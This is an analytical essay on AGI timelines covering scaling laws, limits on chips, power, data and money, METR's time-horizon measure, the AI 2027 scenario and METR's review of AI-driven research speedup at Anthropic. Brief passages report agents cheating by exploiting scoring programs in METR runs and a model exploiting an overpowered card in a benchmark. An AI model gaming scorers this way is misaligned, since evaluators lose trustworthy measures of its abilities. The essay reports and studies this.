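### Why lower loss does not name abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model's abilities can change greatly while its loss barely changes. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem, and the model's probability for these answers rises from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.001 × ln 99, or about 0.005, even though it has mastered hard arithmetic. By the original formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07. A fall of that size could come from several new skills or from slightly better predictions of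 adjectives.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every type of text in a standard collection. It also did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Researchers have also described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have, and "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse at a task, but the formula predicts neither.

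Todd therefore linked compute to abilities by extrapolating benchmark scores and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The third premise depends on those trends continuing and on the benchmarks resembling researchers' work. Scaling laws make steady improvement likely, but they cannot show that the right abilities will improve.

### Chips, electricity, text and money

Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Suppose the largest training run uses 3% of a year's new computing power. If the run grows fivefold each year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, five years later it would use 96% of that year's new computing power, leaving almost nothing for customers. Companies already have to choose between training models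 and serving customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and paying customers faced usage limits and outages.

The leading companies can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, but only for a while, because a company's share cannot exceed 100%. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, that would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in their computing capacity.

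A gigawatt is enough electricity for roughly a million American homes, and the largest AI data centres are close to drawing that much. The power needed to train a leading model has doubled every year, while chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Yearly doubling from 1 gigawatt in 2026 would give 16 gigawatts in 2030, the top of the 4 to 16 gigawatt range that Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect for the largest training runs by then. They also estimated that AI's total power demand in the United States would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, Modern Power Systems reported.

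Larger data centres take longer to build. The company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI estimates that a very large one typically takes one to three years. The construction needed for 2028 therefore has to be under way by now, and much of it is. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit.

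Training text may run short sooner than electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would use about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Chinchilla used. A contributor to the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thought that text was plausibly already a problem for training with 2026 compute and would probably be a serious one by 2028 to 2030. Companies can reuse text, and reinforcement learning lets models produce their own training data. Those data are best where a computer can check the answers, so a shortage of text would probably slow progress in mathematics and programming less than in other work.

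The cost of training a leading model grows about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. Investors have so far been willing to lend very large sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Suppliers guaranteed much of the debt. In the main chip deal, lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part, which the chip company Broadcom backed, and 8.5% on a smaller part that Broadcom did not back and that would be repaid last. Financing is therefore unlikely to be what stops growth next, but there is less money to spare. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June analysis in which the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the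 cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

The second premise looks sound up to 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment, data and energy can continue until 2030. It says the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

### Very capable AI or a slowdown

Todd thought the growth that made AGI plausible by 2030 could not last much longer. A training run ten times larger than those planned for 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and another tenfold increase would cost trillions. He estimated that AI chips might use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use 40%. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and at that rate it would have 300,000 in 2033.

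A simple model shows how much forecasts depend on the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of producing AGI. While effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the yearly chance is about 11%. If hardware and algorithms each improve by only 50% a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold and the yearly chance falls below 4%. Someone who accepts this model should expect AGI either fairly soon or after a long and uncertain wait, and should become less optimistic if 2032 passes without it. *Slowdown After 2028* supports a similar view using chip and data-centre plans. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029, so matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

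The split between AGI and a slowdown is not clear-cut. Todd allowed that the slowdown could be gradual, or that a war over Taiwan, where one company makes all the leading AI chips, could delay everything by several years. Revenue could grow fast enough to pay for bigger training runs, and AI could take over enough research to make up for the shortage of people. Slower growth in compute would not stop progress, since researchers would still be improving algorithms on far more hardware than they have now. But it would be a mistake to extend the recent trend in a straight line to 2040.

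### Whether an ingredient is missing

Even if compute keeps growing, language models might lack something that scaling cannot supply. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks they lack the ability to learn on the job. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that large companies had failed to transform their work with language models because it was hard to get normal human-like labour out of the models, not because managers were too stodgy. He drew on his own attempts to build small tools with them, on which he estimated he had spent over a hundred hours. A new employee may not be much use in the first month but improves with every correction. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it begins each task much as it began the last one, apart from any notes the surrounding software gives it.

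AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Patel later argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a company can train particular skills for next year's product while other researchers work on general learning, which weakens the dilemma. A reply to Patel in Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, described learning on the job as "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model that can find the right records and read them quickly will seem to adapt, even though its parameters never change. The reply predicted that this would feel like rapid adaptation by about 2027.

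Epoch AI tested this disagreement with a benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which models repeatedly play an obscure card-based board game and take notes that they can use in later attempts. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence of learning. Leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert human players. *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI page listing that researcher's work, reports that in October GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Finding the card was good play, but it is not evidence that the model gets better with practice.

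On the other hand, Astra worked out the rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. The best models can evidently learn a good deal within one session, while everything relevant is still available to them. Patel's objection still applies, but only to skill that builds up over months. This matters for the third premise because a researcher's judgement develops that way.

François Chollet, who devised the original ARC benchmark, makes a related objection about generalisation. He argues that AI companies pay large numbers of people to write new examples wherever a model fails, which fixes that failure and makes the model look more intelligent without making it better at new kinds of problems. The results from 2026 are mixed. Within months, leading models went from barely being able to win the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting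 and up to 20% at the hardest, which is hard to explain by patching alone. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, up from 2.5% when the benchmark began.

Todd considered this unevenness the best argument against his own view. Messy tasks rarely have answers that a computer can check quickly, so it is hard to train models on them with reinforcement learning, and the text that models learn from contains few worked examples. If AI research is mostly messy, models could get full marks on every benchmark and still be only assistants. The interviewer Rob Wiblin, reviewing the evidence in 2026, listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting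 AGI. Scores on the freelance benchmark have risen sixfold, which suggests that the gap is closing, but they started very low.

Others object that scaling has diminishing returns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the gains from scaling up pretraining have levelled off, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the gains from scaling are running out. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives them some support, since halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 50 times the compute. The training run that Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030 would use about 340,000 times Chinchilla's compute to remove roughly nine-tenths of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. But the argument from scaling doesn't depend on better returns than these, and overall progress has sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the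 first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

That acceleration came largely from a new source, so the critics may have been right about pretraining alone. Pretraining still matters, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to large bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Diminishing returns are a stronger objection when applied to money, since each further step costs several times as much and customers have to find the result worth paying for.

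Finally, AGI may need ideas that nobody has had yet. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed in 2022 that no language model would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about this. That does not refute LeCun's broader view that machines need a better model of the physical world, but it is a reason to be less confident about what AI systems lack. By 2025, LeCun thought that human-level AI might be only several years away.

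Todd expected researchers to find a new driver of progress every one or two years, as they had with reasoning. Language models were an obscure research topic in 2018, so even a completely new approach might not take decades to mature, especially with today's compute and software. But the timing of new ideas is hard to predict. If learning on the job needs one that takes until the mid-2030s, researchers will probably still be looking for it after the fastest growth in compute has ended.

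## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Many people who forecast AGI, including Todd, use a measurement by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, to judge how much work a model can do. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, then works out how long a task an AI is likely to complete. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called this benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

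### How METR measures a time horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, a three-second task, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times as fast. A computer scores every task.

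METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts, which took people a total of 2,529 hours. They had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

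Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR now runs each agent six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting the scoring program. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, an agent succeeds if it matches the average score people reached in about eight hours.

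Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β (beta) sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

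Suppose an agent attempts five tasks at each of three lengths, six times per task, for 30 attempts at each length. It succeeds 24 times on the 15-minute tasks, 15 times on the one-hour tasks and 6 times on the four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so making a task four times as long divides the odds by four. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly, because the odds are *h*/*t*. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1. On the same curve, its chance of completing a 16-hour task is 6%. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes.

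A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore helps with only some of its failures. A task also has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task.

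### Results from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Among the leading models, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Part of the improvement came from handling mistakes better. In 12 of 31 failed runs sampled, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model.

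In January 2026 METR released a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old set. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as METR's latest estimate on the old tasks. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

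Some of this acceleration came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But growth was also faster on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

In the table, the figure for GPT-2 comes from the original tasks and the others from the larger set.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
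|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | — |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

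The last row surprised even people who work on the measurement. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The estimates for the newest models are also the least certain. When an agent completes almost every task in the set, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on a few very long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the original rate. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements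 above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

METR therefore needed harder tests. It published the newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks, with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the leading models passed Cotra's January estimate for the end of the year with months to spare.

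### Extrapolating to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours. A horizon of 16 hours therefore has to double about 3.4 times to reach it. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. Counting from May 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2028 | June 2030 |
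| 4 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by ten months and the second by 21. An error in the starting point matters less because it moves every date by the same amount. If the true horizon in May was 8 hours, each date comes one doubling later, which is four or seven months. The required success rate matters about as much as the doubling time. If horizons at 80% success are five times shorter, requiring that rate delays each date by 2.3 doublings, or nine to 16 months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without checking it.

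Astra's result supports the faster rate. A horizon of 16 hours in May would reach 40 hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every seven. OpenAI released Astra in September. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two horizons on different tasks. If the horizon continued from 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in about April 2027, at least a year earlier than Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

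Both rows of the table assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR did not try an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to bend, so past results cannot rule one out. If training compute grows much more slowly from about 2028, AI would probably be able to complete tasks that take a working month before the slowdown at either rate, but at seven months per doubling it would reach tasks that take a working year only after the slowdown.

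*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to the same two task lengths, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It describes the results as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. Its error bands cover only the uncertainty from the choice of models, so they don't account for possible problems with METR's tasks.

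### How far to trust the numbers

The human completion times are a weak point in METR's measure. emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR paid people extra for speed or success, and counted them as failing if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit, but a person who would have needed ten hours to finish a task counts as a failure and is left out of the average, which makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

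*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, the whole line on the graph moves up but its slope stays the same.

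ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope of METR's graph. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it underestimated how long those tasks take relative to the easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the graph suggests.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Their estimate was close to METR's assumption overall, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AIs. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

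Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason to be careful about extrapolating the trend. The longest task in that set takes 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again beyond that. Horizons could jump without much improvement in the models if 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 30-hour ones, or stall while the models keep improving if the longer tasks are far more difficult.

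A more basic objection is that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no established scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that without one, nobody can tell whether AI is "improving exponentially" or stalling. METR's results grow exponentially when measured in hours, but they form a straight line when measured in doublings since GPT-2. METR does measure a real quantity, hours of human work, and the growth in those hours is a fact about its tasks. But to predict AGI from that growth, a forecaster must also know how long a time horizon AGI requires, which the graph doesn't show.

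Nathan Witkin, who wrote the Transformer article, goes too far in thinking that we should learn nothing from the graph. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that one of METR's researchers has defended the main findings against the methodological criticism. Two independent reanalyses have also left the upward trend intact. Even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates would shift by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the original rate. Witkin is more convincing when he questions people who post the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

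### From software tasks to AGI

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. One reason is that its human baseline comes from people who are new to the work. The tasks are self-contained, so it is fairer to compare AI with a freelancer or a new employee than with somebody who has worked on the same software for years. Kwa and colleagues tested a few real changes to METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. On work like this, a 16-hour horizon could mean tasks that take an experienced colleague only one to three hours.

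If that gap stays the same size, it only pushes the forecasts back by roughly 9 to 17 months, since a factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings at four months each. But if experienced workers' advantage comes mostly from what they learn on the job, as Dwarkesh Patel argues, the gap might be larger for longer projects, which depend more on that knowledge.

METR's tasks are scored automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so METR may be measuring AI where it improves fastest. Kwa and colleagues checked for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is moderately good evidence that progress isn't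 confined to tidy problems, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

An automatic score can also miss defects that matter to an employer. METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a test in which the maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

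METR also found that horizons differ widely between fields, though they show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AGI, as the LEAP panel defines it, must do well in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it would not arrive until AI did well in the one where it is furthest behind. If horizons there are a thousand times shorter than in software and grow at the same rate, that occupation is ten doublings, or three to six years, behind software.

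The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which the time a person needed for a video-understanding task poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it. They also cite another group's similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time does not predict success, time horizons are not very meaningful, and extrapolations from them are even less so.

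The November tests included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of fast timelines, was not surprised that they did poorly on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

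Two kinds of task are a small sample, but these results are harder to fit into the optimists' argument than the gap between contractors and maintainers. A forecaster can allow for a model that is five times worse by adding a few doublings, but has no growth rate to extend when a model produces nothing useful. Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, so the failure bears on whether AI can speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates that question directly.

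## AI 2027 and the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends in compute or time horizons mostly assume that people will keep doing the research. AI companies have begun to give that work to their own models. If the models speed up research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up further. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, and the current forecasts with the earliest dates for AGI depend on it.

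### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI provides more research labour, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. A simple growth equation, of the kind economists use for research, has a term for each effect:

g = k × L^a / S^d

*S* is the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much the software gets out of a given amount of compute, and *g* is the growth rate of *S*. *L* is the amount of research labour, from people and AI together. The exponent *a* sets how much extra labour helps when the compute for experiments stays the same, and *d* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. *k* is a constant.

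As long as people do all the research, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, and software that is twice as good provides twice as much labour from the same chips. *L* then rises in step with *S*, and apart from a change in the constant the equation becomes

g = k × S^(a − d)

Each improvement speeds up the next one if *a* is larger than *d*, and slows it down if *a* is smaller. Nobody knows either exponent well, but if *a* were 0.5 and *d* were 0.3, each doubling of *S* would make progress 15% faster, and after ten doublings it would be four times as fast. If *d* were 0.7 instead, each doubling would make progress 13% slower, and after ten doublings it would be a quarter as fast.

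A shortage of compute makes *a* smaller, because researchers have to test their ideas, and a model that generates ideas a hundred times as fast doesn't shorten the training runs needed to test them. The value of *a* may also fall as labour becomes plentiful, in which case the loop would speed up for a while and then fade. Progress could continue even then, since companies could still buy more chips and AI might be doing far more research than people ever did.

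### The scenario of April 2025

The best-known account of such a loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a company called OpenBrain that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 its agents can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while more specialised coding agents begin to change how programmers work. Late that year OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres, for a model with 200 times GPT-4's training compute. Its models then take over more and more of its research, and superhuman AI arrives in 2027.

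Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 in which he foresaw the export controls on AI chips and the practice of letting models reason in steps. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research institute RAND. The writers worked through the story one period at a time, basing each on the last, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the ending they wrote first, the race between companies and countries continues. They added a second ending, in which developers slow down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

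Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median falls in 2029.

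A detailed story also has many parts that can fail separately, so the whole of it is unlikely to come true. Its pace can usefully be compared with actual events, especially its forecast of how much AI speeds up research.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

In December 2025, the group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which put its forecast dates roughly three to five years later than its April model had. In 2026, the group moved the dates earlier.

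*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to most people's idea of AGI. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

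Much of that change came from METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgement, since METR's data do not show what horizon is enough.

By August the group preferred a different method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to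 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting value has a fairly small effect on the date. An experiment by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would take 6.6 doublings and delay the date by only a year. Doubling every ten months instead of every five would delay it by 21 months.

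The evidence for the growth rate came largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees assessed themselves. Average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. METR (2026) had already criticised such a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee do everything, meetings included, at four times the speed. It calls this very unlikely, but says that if it were true, AGI should be expected much sooner.

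In August, Kokotajlo's overall median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070, so even the people closest to the scenario did not agree that the loop was about to begin.

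### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

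METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. It controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

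Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

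That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

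The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal results rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace, an explanation that would fit the public models alone. Including the internal results also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The baseline was not especially slow for the industry, since it already includes the faster progress that Epoch AI links to reasoning models, but Anthropic may have had a slow stretch of its own before late 2025.

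Index points have no natural unit, so "twice as fast" has no obvious meaning. One way to give it one is to assume that capabilities follow effective compute. At twice the pace, Todd's twelvefold yearly growth becomes 144-fold. If each tenfold increase again has a 10% chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance rises from 11% to 20%.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

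The published evidence for the 80% is thin because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, including measures of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and it would apply to exactly the evidence that shows how a company is speeding up. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

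Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence that a company's research has doubled in speed appeals to investors, although here it also drew attention to risks that Anthropic's chief executive was warning about. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat less likely to reflect their wishes.

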